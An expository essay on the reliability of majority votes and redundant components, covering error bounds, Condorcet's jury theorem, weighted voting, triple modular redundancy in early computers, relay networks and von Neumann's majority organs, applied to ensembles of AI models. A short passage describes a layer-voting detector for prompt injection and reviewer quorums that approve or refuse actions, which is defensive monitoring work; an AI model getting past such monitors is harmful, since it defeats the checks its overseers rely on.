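| Components | Exact | Chernoff, 0.6ⁿ | Hoeffding, e^(−0.32n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.216 | 0.383 |
| 5 | 0.00856 | 0.0778 | 0.202 |
| 7 | 0.00273 | 0.0280 | 0.106 |
| 9 | 0.00089 | 0.0101 | 0.056 |

With nine components, the Chernoff bound is 11 times too high and the Hoeffding bound 63 times. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each component contributes between 0 and 1 errors, and doesn't account for how little the outcome varies when p is small. Even for perfect components, it gives an upper bound of e^(−n/2) on the failure probability, which is 8% for five components. However, the two bounds nearly coincide when p is close to one half, and Hoeffding's is easy to solve for n. An ensemble with n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2(½ − p)²) is large enough to bring the majority's error below δ.

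### Why the exponent cannot be improved

The Chernoff bound overstates the error at every n in the table, so one might expect a cleverer proof to find a faster exponential decline. None can. The binomial tail is at least as large as its first term, the probability that exactly (n + 1)/2 components are wrong. The coefficient in that term is the largest of the n + 1 coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, n), which add up to 2ⁿ, so it is at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1). Hence

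P(majority fails) ≥ (4p(1 − p))^(n/2) × √(p/(1 − p)) / (n + 1).

The lower and upper bounds differ by a constant times n + 1, which is negligible next to an exponential when n is large. For nine components with p = 0.1, the bounds put the majority's error between 0.00034 and 0.0101. In the table, each additional pair of components multiplies the exact error by 0.28, then 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. The ratio approaches 0.36, the factor in the Chernoff bound.

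A different voting rule would not help either. If all components have the same failure probability p below one half and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the answer with more votes is more probable, so any rule that sometimes picks the other answer errs at least as often. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (2024), a paper on combining many weak classifiers, uses this fact to prove a limit for every function of n votes. If each vote is correct with probability ½ + γ for some small γ, the function errs with probability at least e^(−Cγ²n)/C for some constant C. Hoeffding's bound has the same form with γ = ½ − p, so a different rule could improve only the constants.

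### Thresholds other than one half

The general form of the bound applies to quorums. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses it for a detector of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Several layers of the model's network vote on whether the input contains an attack, and the detector raises an alarm if the share voting yes reaches a quorum. If each layer gives a false alarm on at most 10% of harmless inputs and the layers err independently, then for any fixed quorum above 10%, the probability of a false alarm falls exponentially with the number of voting layers. The paper assumes that non-adjacent layers are approximately independent, although all of them process the same input in sequence.

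The relative entropy also quantifies the trade-off between wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Suppose 20 reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of bad actions and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones, all independently. With a quorum of 11, the Chernoff bound on the probability of a wrong approval is 4 in a million, and the bound for a wrong refusal is 37 in a million. Raising the quorum to 14 lowers the bound for wrong approvals to about one in a billion but raises the bound for wrong refusals to 1.1%.

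The derivation also works when components give any scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers, with p as the average score. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the relative entropy bound to an ensemble that averages scores for how harmful each model's output is and compares the average with a threshold.

The premises are sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. For example, a hierarchy of majorities with 81 workers is certain to withstand only 15 wrong ones. With p = 20%, the expected number of wrong workers is above 16, so premise 4 fails for this rule. The hierarchy still almost always returns the right answer, because independent errors seldom fall in the few patterns that make it fail. However, its error rate falls more slowly than a flat majority's as workers are added. With 27 workers, it is 0.27%, compared with 0.023% for the flat vote.

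### How many components a target requires

When each component fails independently with probability p = 0.1, a majority vote needs 23 components to bring its error probability below one in a million. The exact error is 0.47 in a million with 23 components and 1.35 in a million with 21. The Chernoff bound would call for 29 components, and Hoeffding's bound for 45. Each tenfold reduction in error requires four or five more components, so a 10,000-fold reduction, from 1% to one in a million, takes only 18 more.

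Patel and colleagues aim for 3.4 errors per million, the Six Sigma quality-control standard, and claim to reach it with 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. If the agents' errors are independent, this claim is consistent with the binomial tail, which gives 5.8 errors per million for 11 agents and 1.0 for 13.

Weaker components are far more expensive. The next table gives the smallest odd number of components that brings the majority's error below 1%.

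| Component error | Components needed | Components by Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 15 |
| 20% | 13 | 27 |
| 30% | 31 | 59 |
| 40% | 133 | 231 |
| 45% | 539 | 923 |

A small ensemble helps little when each component is wrong 45% of the time. With nine such components, the majority is still wrong 37.9% of the time. On average 4.05 of the nine are wrong, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the five errors needed for a wrong majority are common. With 539 components, the average is 243 errors, and a wrong majority takes 270, which is more than two standard deviations above the average. The distance between the average number of errors and half the ensemble grows in proportion to the number of components n, while the standard deviation grows only as √n. Halving the gap between the error rate p and one half, for example by raising p from 40% to 45%, therefore requires about four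 times as many components to keep the same failure probability.

Chernoff (1952), in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, introduced his bound to make this sort of comparison between statistical tests. He assigned an index ρ to each test based on a sum of observations, and used the ratio of two tests' ln ρ values to calculate how many times as many observations the worse test needs. For a majority vote, ρ is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.6 at p = 0.1 and 0.917 at p = 0.3. The ratio of the logarithms is 5.9, so when the target failure probability is very low, about six components with a 30% error rate are needed to replace each component with a 10% error rate. If the cheap models fail independently, the choice between six of them and one good model then depends on price.

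### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the same result in 1785, for people instead of machines. In the version Karge and Rudolph give in *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier*, an odd number of voters choose independently between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability, which is greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of voters and approaches 1 as that number goes to infinity.

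The Chernoff bound proves the second part and also shows how fast the failure probability falls. The first part follows from what happens when two voters join an odd number n. They can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. Among such close votes, wrong and right majorities occur in the ratio p to 1 − p. The two new voters overturn a wrong majority if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², and a right majority if both are wrong, which has probability p². Corrections are therefore more likely than new errors if p(1 − p)² > (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p < ½.

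When p is above one half, the inequality reverses, and each additional pair of components makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Since 133 components that are each wrong 40% of the time have a majority that is right 99% of the time, by symmetry 133 components that are each wrong 60% of the time have a majority that is wrong 99% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that at exactly one half, the votes carry no information about the answer. Voting therefore doesn't help with a task that the components usually get wrong. Patel and colleagues recommend splitting such a task into simpler steps or giving it to a more capable model.

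The theorem extends to plurality votes among more than two answers. Karge and Rudolph credit this extension to List and Goodin, who required only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. *Odds Law* shows that if there are M possible answers and the correct one is expected to lead every other by a share θ of the votes, plurality errs with probability at most (M − 1)e^(−nθ²/2) for n components. For components that are right 40% of the time and choose each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, θ is 0.1, and the bound falls below 1% at about 1,060 components.

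Exact formulas for plurality voting are harder to derive. Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019), in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*, found a mistake in an earlier formula, which treated the number of votes for the correct answer as independent of the largest number for any wrong answer. These two numbers are dependent even when the voters are independent, because each vote for the correct answer leaves one fewer for the wrong answers.

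### Components with different error rates

Real ensembles often combine models of different quality. The bounds still hold if p is the average error rate. In step 2 of the derivation, each component then has its own factor, 1 − pᵢ + pᵢeˢ. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so the bound for an unequal ensemble is no higher than the bound for an equal one with the same average. It follows that the probability that a majority of independent voters is right approaches 1 as voters are added, if their average probability of being right exceeds one half. Karge and Rudolph attribute this generalisation to Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989).

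For the failure probability to fall exponentially, the components' average accuracy has to exceed one half by a fixed margin, however large the ensemble becomes. Suppose a designer can enlarge the ensemble only by using weaker models, so that n components each have an error rate of ½ − 1/n. Each component is still right more often than wrong, but the majority's error rate approaches one half as n grows.

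Nor does an average below one half mean that the vote beats its best member. Take three independent components with error rates of 1%, 20% and 20%. The majority is wrong in two kinds of cases:

- The first component is wrong and at least one of the others is too: 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036.
- The first component is right but both others are wrong: 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396.

The total is 4.3%, more than four times the error rate of the first component alone. Nearly all of it comes from cases where the two weak components outvote the strong one. If the first component has error rate p₁, the majority's error rate is 0.04 + 0.32p₁, so voting helps only if p₁ exceeds 1/17, or 5.9%.

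Adding more weak components eventually makes the majority more reliable than the single good component, as the theorem implies, but the improvement is slow. When four components that each fail 20% of the time vote with one that fails 1% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.9% of the time. With eight weak components, it is wrong 1.09% of the time. It takes ten to lower the failure rate to 0.66%, below the good component's 1%.

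Condorcet's conclusion that more voters always help also fails here, for ensembles of any size. Suppose two components with error rate r join n components with error rate p. By the same reasoning as before, the new components help only if p(1 − r)² > (1 − p)r². For p = 0.1, r must be below 25%. Two components that are wrong 30% of the time would make the majority worse whether they joined one component or a thousand, although the harm to a thousand would be minute. Karge and Rudolph likewise show that steady improvement can fail for arbitrarily large groups in their more general setting.

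### The optimal weights

The cure is to give better components more weight. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the components fail independently with known error rates pᵢ. If the right answer is yes, the components that voted yes are right and those that voted no are wrong, so the probability of this pattern of votes is the product of (1 − pᵢ) over the yes votes and pᵢ over the no votes. If the right answer is no, the two roles are exchanged. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves a factor of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ for each yes vote and the inverse of that factor for each no vote. After taking logarithms, yes is the more probable answer exactly when the yes votes have the greater total weight, with

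wᵢ = ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

This rule always picks the more probable answer, so no other rule can err less often. Berend and Kontorovich credit it to Nitzan and Paroush in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. When all components have the same error rate, their weights are equal and the rule is an ordinary majority vote. A component that is right half the time gets weight zero, and one that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so its yes counts as a no. If one answer is more likely beforehand, the rule adds the logarithm of that answer's prior odds to the sum of weighted votes.

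A component with a 1% error rate has weight 4.60, and one with a 20% error rate has weight 1.39. In the example of three, the two weak components have a combined weight of 2.77 and can never outvote the first, so the weighted vote is wrong 1% of the time, the same as the first component alone. With four weak components, the combined weight of 5.55 exceeds 4.60, so the system follows the first component unless all four contradict it. The error rate falls to 0.75%, compared with 2.9% for an unweighted majority of the same five.

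Berend and Kontorovich also bound the weighted vote's error probability. They define the *committee potential* Φ as the sum of (½ − pᵢ)wᵢ over all components and prove that the error probability is at most e^(−Φ/2). They also prove a lower bound that falls exponentially in Φ, so a weighted vote is highly reliable if and only if Φ is large. For n equal components with p = 0.1, the upper bound is e^(−0.44n), which lies between Hoeffding's e^(−0.32n) and Chernoff's e^(−0.51n).

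Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound for a weighted vote when the components differ widely in accuracy. If one component is nearly perfect, its weight dominates the formula and the bound never falls below e^(−½), or about 61%, even though the actual error probability is close to zero. Berend and Kontorovich avoid this problem by using a sharper inequality from Kearns and Saul that accounts for each component's error rate.

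### When the error rates are estimates

In practice the pᵢ are estimated from tests. If the observed error rates are put directly into the formula for the weights, a component that made no errors in 20 tests gets an infinite weight and overrides all the others. If two such components disagree, the vote is undefined, which Berend and Kontorovich count as an error. They point out that when the true error rates are unknown, no single rule is best for all possible values. Weights calculated from observed error rates come close to the optimal ones once every component has made a good number of errors in testing. For a component that is wrong 1% of the time, that takes many hundreds of tests.

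A more cautious weight for short tests is the observed share of right answers minus one half. It is never infinite, and it gives some guarantee for large ensembles even after a single test per component. But it cannot make use of one outstanding component. For error rates of 1%, 20% and 20%, the weights would be about 0.49, 0.30 and 0.30, so the two weak components would again outvote the strong one and the error rate would return to 4.3%.

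A Bayesian method avoids both problems by starting from a prior belief about each error rate. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at first, a component that was right in k of m tests has weight ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). A component that was right in all of 20 tests has a weight of 3.04. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the Bayesian rule is optimal for the chosen prior, but they could not calculate its error probability and left that as an open problem.

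Suppose three models take 50 tests each, and the first is right in all 50, the second in 45 and the third in 30. Their weights are then 3.93, 2.04 and 0.39. The second and third together cannot outvote the first, so the weighted vote always returns the first model's answer. If the 50 tests were really ten runs on each of five inputs, these weights would reflect too much confidence in the test results, because ten runs on the same input are not ten independent tests.

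Rough estimates are often good enough, because a small error in a weight matters only if it changes which groups of components can outvote which others. In the three-component example, the designer needs to know only whether the first component's error rate is below 5.9%. A component with exactly that error rate would pass 100 tests in a row about 0.2% of the time, so 100 passes are strong evidence that the other two should not be able to outvote it.

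Another way to use test results is to exclude weak components instead of weighting them. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), each agent keeps estimating its own reliability from feedback on past tasks, and votes only if the probability that it is right more than half the time exceeds a threshold. Under a uniform prior, an agent with three right answers and two wrong ones reaches a probability of about 65%, so it would vote with a threshold of 50% and abstain with one of 75%. This removes agents that would lower the average reliability below one half, and Karge proves a version of Condorcet's theorem for those that remain. It would not help the ensemble with error rates of 1%, 20% and 20%, because all three are right well over half the time and would keep voting with equal weight.

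## What reliability engineering found about redundant hardware

Hardware engineers usually calculate with the probability that a component works, which they call its *reliability* R, so R = 1 − p. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied computers for spacecraft and certain military uses, where nobody could repair them during operation. A typical requirement was 95% reliability over about a hundred hours, roughly how long a computer of the day ran on average before failing. Lyons and Vanderkulk estimated that without redundancy, every part would have to last about twenty times as long to meet this requirement.

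Their remedy was TMR. For three modules that fail independently, the formula for the three spam classifiers, expressed in successes instead of errors, becomes

R_TMR = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

The change in reliability compared with one module is

R_TMR − R = R(2R − 1)(1 − R),

which is positive only when R lies between one half and 1. Near R = 1 the system's failure probability is about 3p², so TMR helps good modules most. A 1% failure probability falls to 0.03%, a 34-fold improvement, while a 30% failure probability falls only to 21.6%. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore recommended redundancy as a supplement to reliable parts and simple designs. In a system that is unreliable to begin with, they warned, it is of little use and can do harm.

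### Mission time and mean time to failure

Electronic parts also fail for good, which makes reliability depend on time. The simplest model is a constant failure rate λ, under which a working module is as likely to fail in its thousandth hour as in its first. Its reliability after time t is e^(−λt) and its mean time to failure is 1/λ. With three such modules and a perfect voter,

R_TMR(t) = 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt).

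TMR helps only while each module's reliability is above one half, which is until t = ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ. For modules with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours, the chances of failure are:

| Hours of operation | One module fails | TMR fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 693 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 95% |

The mean time to failure of the TMR system is the sum of two waiting times. Three working modules together fail at the rate 3λ, so the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average. The remaining two fail at the rate 2λ, which adds 1/(2λ). The total is 5/(6λ), or 833 hours, so the system has a shorter mean life than a single module, which lasts 1/λ on average.

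The TMR system has a shorter mean life than a single module because, after the first failure, the vote needs both remaining modules, and two modules in series are less reliable than one. The mean also gives much weight to long lives, and a single module has a 14% chance of surviving 2,000 hours, compared with 5% for the TMR system. But a spacecraft with a two-day mission gains nothing from a computer that might have run for months afterwards. For a short mission, the relevant comparison is how long reliability stays above 99%, which is 10 hours for one module and 61 hours for the TMR system. *Improvement of Electronic-Computer Reliability through the Use of Redundancy* (Brown, Tierney and Wasserman, 1961) likewise assessed majority voting for operating periods that are short compared with the mean time to failure.

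Adding modules does not lengthen the mean life of a majority system. In general, a *k-out-of-n* system works as long as at least k of its n modules do, and with independent failures its reliability is

Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

A series system has k = n, a parallel system has k = 1, and TMR has k = 2 and n = 3. The waiting times add up as before, so the mean time to failure is (1/λ)(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n). For three out of five this is 783 hours. At 100 hours the five-module system has a 0.7% chance of having failed, compared with 2.5% for TMR. But as a majority system grows, its mean life shrinks towards 693 hours, when on average half the modules have failed. A very large system almost certainly fails close to that time.

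A trained AI model does not wear out like this, and a wrong answer to one question need not affect the next. The formula for a single vote therefore applies to AI more directly than the time formulas do. The time formulas become relevant when faults persist, for example when an agent stores a false statement in its memory and keeps acting on it.

### Repair and spares

Repair changes the result because the system fails only if a second module breaks down before someone has replaced the first. Suppose a replacement takes 10 hours on average. The chance that one of the two remaining modules fails within that time is about 1 in 51, so the system survives 50 first failures on average before one proves fatal. With a repair rate μ, the mean time to failure is

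(5λ + μ)/(6λ²),

assuming that repair times, like lifetimes, follow an exponential distribution. For λ = 1/1,000 and μ = 1/10 per hour this is 17,500 hours, compared with 833 without repair.

A repair crew has to know that a module has failed, but a voter that only masks errors doesn't show this. Lyons and Vanderkulk note that voting circuits can be modified to detect and locate failures, and that a crew can replace faulty units while the computer keeps running without error. Some failures can be fixed without replacing hardware. An experimental machine from 1979 ran three commercial microcomputers in step and compared their outputs at every clock period. Its main novelty was a way to recover from soft errors, which lightning or alpha particles can cause without damaging the circuits.

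A computer that no crew can reach can carry its own spares. NASA guidance on spaceborne computers describes two such designs, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's experimental STAR computer and the processor for the OAO-B satellite. Both keep spare units unpowered and switch them in when they detect a permanent fault. If unpowered units don't age and the switch never fails, each spare adds 1/(3λ) to the mean life of a TMR system, or 333 hours in the example. One spare raises the mean life to 1,167 hours, longer than a single module's.

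A designer can also lengthen the mean life by having the system drop one of the two working modules along with the first one that fails, because it then depends on one module instead of two. Its mean life is 1/(3λ) + 1/λ, or 1,333 hours, and it is more reliable than a single module at every t. However, the voter has to identify the failed module correctly, and nothing checks the last module's output. Choosing among such schemes was an open problem for some time. Dorrough (1969) found convincing arguments for self-repair throughout the literature but no method for deciding which techniques improve reliability most.

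### Duplicating parts or whole systems

A designer with twice the necessary hardware can build two complete systems or one system with two copies of each part. Suppose a system needs all ten of its parts, and each is 99% reliable, with independent failures. A single system with no spare parts fails 9.6% of the time. If there are two complete systems and only one has to work, both fail 0.91% of the time. With two copies of each part, both copies of a given part fail 0.01% of the time, so the whole system fails 0.10% of the time.

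Duplicating the parts is never worse under three conditions:

- One working copy is enough at each position.
- Replacing a failed part with a working one never makes the system fail.
- The connections between the copies don't fail.

If either of the two complete systems works, its working parts are sufficient for the task. The other arrangement has the same parts in the same positions, so it works too. It can also work when both complete systems are down. For example, if part 1 has failed in the first system and part 2 in the second, the two systems together still contain a working copy of each part. Like the guarantee for majority voting, this argument holds for each pattern of failures separately, so it does not require failures to be independent, but it does require the parts to fail in the same way in both arrangements.

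A pair of memories in the NASA guidance uses this advantage. When the memory in use makes an error, the computer switches instantly to the other and uses it until it makes an error. The pair fails only if both memories fail at the same storage location at the same time. If each memory were treated as an indivisible unit, one bad location in each would disable both.

If a system needs all its parts, voting on each part is at least as reliable as voting on complete systems. When two of three complete copies work, every position has at least two working parts, so the vote at each position also succeeds. In the ten-part example, one vote on the output of three complete systems fails 2.6% of the time, and a vote after every part fails 0.3%. But voting on the parts can be worse for systems with internal alternatives. Suppose a system works if either of its two parts does. Only the first part works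 in copy A, only the second in copy B, and neither in copy C. A and B both work and would win a vote among complete systems, but a vote at each position fails because only one of the three parts there works.

Lyons and Vanderkulk applied voting at the level of parts to meet the requirement for spacecraft. A computer that has to run for its own mean time to failure has a reliability of e⁻¹, or 37%. Triplicating it as a whole would lower this to 31%. If a designer divides it into m equally reliable modules and triplicates each one, with perfect voters in between, the reliability is

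(3e^(−2/m) − 2e^(−3/m))ᵐ.

With 60 modules this reaches 95%. It approaches 100% as the modules become smaller, because each is then much more reliable than the whole computer. Modules of unequal reliability give a worse result, so Lyons and Vanderkulk advise making them as equally reliable as possible.

### What an unreliable voter costs

The perfect voters in that calculation do not exist. Since a single voter is in series with the modules, a voter with reliability V lowers the reliability of a TMR system to

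V(3R² − 2R³).

This exceeds R only if V(3R − 2R²) > 1. The expression 3R − 2R² is largest at R = ¾, where it equals 9/8, so TMR cannot help unless V is above 8/9, or 88.9%. Even above that threshold, the voter may not be reliable enough for the modules it serves. A voter with 95% reliability helps only modules with reliabilities between 56% and 94%, and modules that are 99% reliable need a voter above 99.03%. A simple majority circuit easily achieves this, but a language model that has to decide whether free-text answers agree may not.

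Even with perfect modules, the system is as likely to fail as its voter. Voting on the results of several voters does not remove this limit, because an unreliable part has to take that vote too. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, a review of the mathematician John von Neumann's research, Shannon (1958) called this a "Who will watch the watchman" type of situation.

Engineers can reduce the problem by triplicating the voters. Each of the three voters receives the outputs of all three modules and passes its result to one copy of the next module. If a voter fails, the copy it feeds gets a wrong input and probably returns a wrong output, but the next voters receive correct outputs from the other two copies. A faulty voter then does no more damage than a faulty module. If the computer has to deliver a single result, this protection ends at the last stage, because whatever combines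 the three outputs is again in series with the rest of the system.

The computer that guided the Saturn rockets used triple modular redundancy (TMR), with a separate voter for each copy of the next stage, so that no single faulty voter could corrupt all three channels. Most TMR systems use only one voter, because a voter is much simpler than the modules and so less likely to fail. Separate voters don't help against a fault in something else the channels share, such as a power supply. The beta-factor model estimates how often one such shared cause makes several components fail.

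With triplicated voters, Lyons and Vanderkulk could calculate how finely to divide a computer. Each voter is in series with the module it feeds, so its reliability multiplies the module's. For a voter reliability of 99.9% and the same long mission, their formula gives:

| Modules | Reliability | Hardware compared with an unprotected computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3 times |
| 10 | 77% | 3.03 times |
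| 67 | 95% | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 6 times |
| 10,000 | 96.4% | 33 times |

Reliability peaks at about 1,000 modules, where each module is as likely to fail as the voting circuitry that feeds it. Beyond that, the added voters cause more failures than dividing the system further prevents. At the optimum, half the hardware is voters. Lyons and Vanderkulk doubted that this was practical and pointed out that far fewer modules do nearly as well. With 500, the failure probability is only 12.5% above the minimum, and the system needs 4.5 times the original hardware instead of six times.

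A part that serves many others needs separate treatment. One example is a timing generator that sends pulses to all the modules. A designer might install three generators, each driving one copy of every module, with no voters in between. If one generator fails, its whole channel fails, and one more failure in either of the other two channels stops the computer. A single shared generator stops the computer only if it fails itself. Three generators are three times as likely to produce a failure as one, so the single generator is safer once the chance of a failure in the other two channels exceeds one third. If the generators are equally reliable, this happens after about a fifth of the mean time to failure of the unprotected modules.

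Lyons and Vanderkulk checked these rules with a simulation on an IBM 704. It picked component failures at random, one after another, until the simulated computer failed, and repeated this many times for several designs. Among the parts without voters, using their rule to choose which to triplicate gave better results than triplicating all or none. The simulation assumed that components fail independently, so it tested the approximations in the formulas but not that assumption.

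Larger ensembles need larger voters. Parhami reports in *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm* that the complexity of voting circuits grows faster than the number of inputs, and that failures in them tend to be critical. Some simplified voters can also return an answer that no module gave, even when the hardware works. For example, a voter that takes the majority of each bit separately would combine the five outputs 110, 000, 110, 101 and 001 into 100. The same can happen if a voter merges structured AI answers field by field, for instance by taking the street from one address and the city from another.

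Parhami's alternative compares whole values using the Boyer-Moore algorithm, which repeatedly discards two unequal answers. If one answer has a majority, this cannot remove all its copies, so it is the only one left. Without a majority the leftover answer is meaningless, so a second circuit counts how many modules support it and cancels the computation if there are too few. The same circuit can require a larger majority, such as four out of five. If five independent modules are each 90% reliable, this lowers the chance of a wrong output from 0.86% to at most 0.05%, but about 8% of runs then produce no accepted result. Parhami's design is fast because such runs are very rare when modules err at most 1% of the time, but many AI models err more often than that.

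### Reliable circuits from unreliable relays

Redundant components don't need a separate voter if the wiring itself combines them. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, studied circuits made of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. A relay's contact can fail by staying open when it should close, or by closing when it should be open. Wiring two contacts in series protects against one wrongly closing, because current flows only when both are closed, while wiring them in parallel protects against one wrongly staying open.

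Four contacts can protect against both. Connect two in series, do the same with another two, and put the pairs in parallel. If each contact is closed with probability p, independently of the others, the network conducts with probability

h(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴.

Suppose each contact is closed 99% of the time when it should be closed and 1% of the time when it should be open. The network then fails to conduct 0.04% of the time when it should, and conducts 0.02% of the time when it should not. A designer can then replace each of the four contacts with a four-contact network. The resulting 16-contact network fails to conduct about 6 times in 10 million when it should, and conducts about 8 times in 100 million when it should not.

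For this network, h(p) equals p at p = 0.618. Repeating the step pushes probabilities above that value towards 1 and those below it towards 0. The TMR formula does the same around 0.5. With this network, a contact that is closed 55% of the time when it should be and 45% of the time when it should not be would end up closed less often in both cases, including when it should be closed. The designer can avoid this by choosing a network for which h(p) equals p at a value between 0.45 and 0.55.

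This is how Moore and Shannon could build circuits of any desired reliability from arbitrarily poor relays. *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* (Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues) slightly overstates this result by extending it to "absolutely random switching devices". If a contact is equally likely to be closed whether or not it should be, the same is true of any network of such contacts. The relays have to carry some information about the right state, just as voters in Condorcet's theorem have to be right more than half the time.

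Contact networks need more contacts than a majority vote needs modules to withstand the same number of faults. To withstand any f faulty contacts, every path through the network must contain at least f + 1 contacts, or f wrongly closed ones could complete it. Every set of contacts whose opening would block the current must also contain at least f + 1 contacts. A network that replaces one contact therefore needs (f + 1)² of them, as Arthurs, Elias and colleagues explain in *Processing and Transmission of Information*. That means four contacts for one fault and 25 for four faults, whereas a majority vote with a perfect voter needs three and nine modules. If some contacts may operate the coils of other relays, very large circuits can withstand a single fault with close to three times the original hardware.

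Moore and Shannon also proposed *hammock* networks, in which the contacts form a brick-wall pattern. These are hard to analyse, and more than sixty years later exact reliability formulas existed for only a few of them, according to *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (Dăuş, Beiu and colleagues, 2018). Drăgoi and colleagues compared hammocks of 64 devices with networks built by repeatedly combining two devices in series or in parallel. The hammocks were more reliable, but a few of the series-and-parallel networks came close with fewer wires, and their reliability was much easier to compute.

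Drăgoi and colleagues estimate that Moore and Shannon's method needs a hundredth to a thousandth of the redundancy that von Neumann's scheme for logic gates does. Part of this advantage comes from Moore and Shannon's assumption that contacts can fail but the wires combining them cannot. AI components have no counterpart to such wires, because their answers have to be read and compared by something that can itself fail.

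## Voting at every step of a long computation

A component needs a much lower error rate to complete a long task than to answer a single question. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a task of s steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ˢ, or about e^(−ps) when p is small. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle commonly used to test language models, this probability falls quickly as disks are added. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that a model with an error rate of 0.1% per move would solve the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time. The 20-disk puzzle takes about a million moves, so the same model would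 make about a thousand errors.

Measured results have roughly this shape. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports how often several models solved the puzzle on their own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the results imply the following error rates, if every move is equally difficult:

| Disks | Moves | Solved | Implied error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 0.06% |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 0.23% |
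| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 0.18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0.10% |

The success rate collapses, but the implied error rate stays between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 400. So the collapse need not mean that the model stops understanding the puzzle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a version with randomly labelled disks, which rules out memorised solutions. The failures in that version fit a build-up of small random errors.

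At the same error rate, more runs succeed when errors cluster in a few of them, because a run fails at its first wrong move and later errors cannot make it fail again. At the extreme, 0.1% of runs could be wrong at every move and the rest perfect, and 99.9% would succeed. *Recurrent Reasoning* is therefore mistaken in treating (1 − p)ˢ as an upper limit on success on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. *Odds Law* shows that if each step has error rate p, the chance of success lies between 1 − sp and 1 − p, however the steps depend on each other.

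### Why the number of votes grows so slowly

The lower of these limits tells a designer how reliable each step has to be. To keep the failure probability of the whole task below δ, it is enough that each step fails with probability at most δ/s, however the failures at different steps are related. If n independent components vote at every step, the vote fails with probability at most e^(−cn), as the Chernoff bound shows. Hence

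n = ln(s/δ)/c

votes per step are enough. The task length s appears only inside the logarithm. With components that are each wrong 10% of the time and a target of 1% for the whole task, a majority vote needs 19 components per step for 1,000 steps and 31 for a million.

A single vote at the end does not have this effect. A component with a 0.1% error rate per step completes 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time, and a million steps practically never, so a vote after a million steps would almost certainly have no right answers to choose from. Voting after every step removes errors before later steps can build on them. Lyons and Vanderkulk relied on this when they divided a computer into many triplicated modules.

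### Von Neumann's majority organs

Each added vote is another chance for a voter to fail. John von Neumann studied this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He assumed that the voters are as unreliable as everything else in the circuit. His basic part, the *majority organ*, takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the value that at least two of them share, but with probability ε it returns the opposite value.

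Suppose the three inputs are each wrong with probability η, independently. Most of them are then wrong with probability m = 3η² − 2η³, the TMR formula. The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the organ works, or if most are right and the organ fails:

η′ = (1 − ε)m + ε(1 − m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three such outputs feed another majority organ, the formula applies again with η′ in place of η. For ε = 1% and inputs that are wrong 20% of the time, the error falls to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1% over four levels and settles at 1.03%. For ε = 20% and the same inputs, the error rises to 26%, 30% and 33% over three levels and approaches 50%, where the output carries no information about the input.

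The boundary between these two outcomes is ε = 1/6. To see why, write η = ½ − d, so that d measures how far the inputs are from pure chance. The recursion becomes

d′ = (1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³).

When d is small, the vote multiplies it by 1.5 and the organ's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The product exceeds 1 only if ε is below 1/6. In that case the error rate settles at

η = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))),

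provided that it starts below one half. This is always a little more than ε, since nothing corrects the last organ. The gain is that errors no longer build up with depth. Without any voting, a signal that passes through 100 organs in a row, each with a 1% error rate, comes out wrong 43% of the time.

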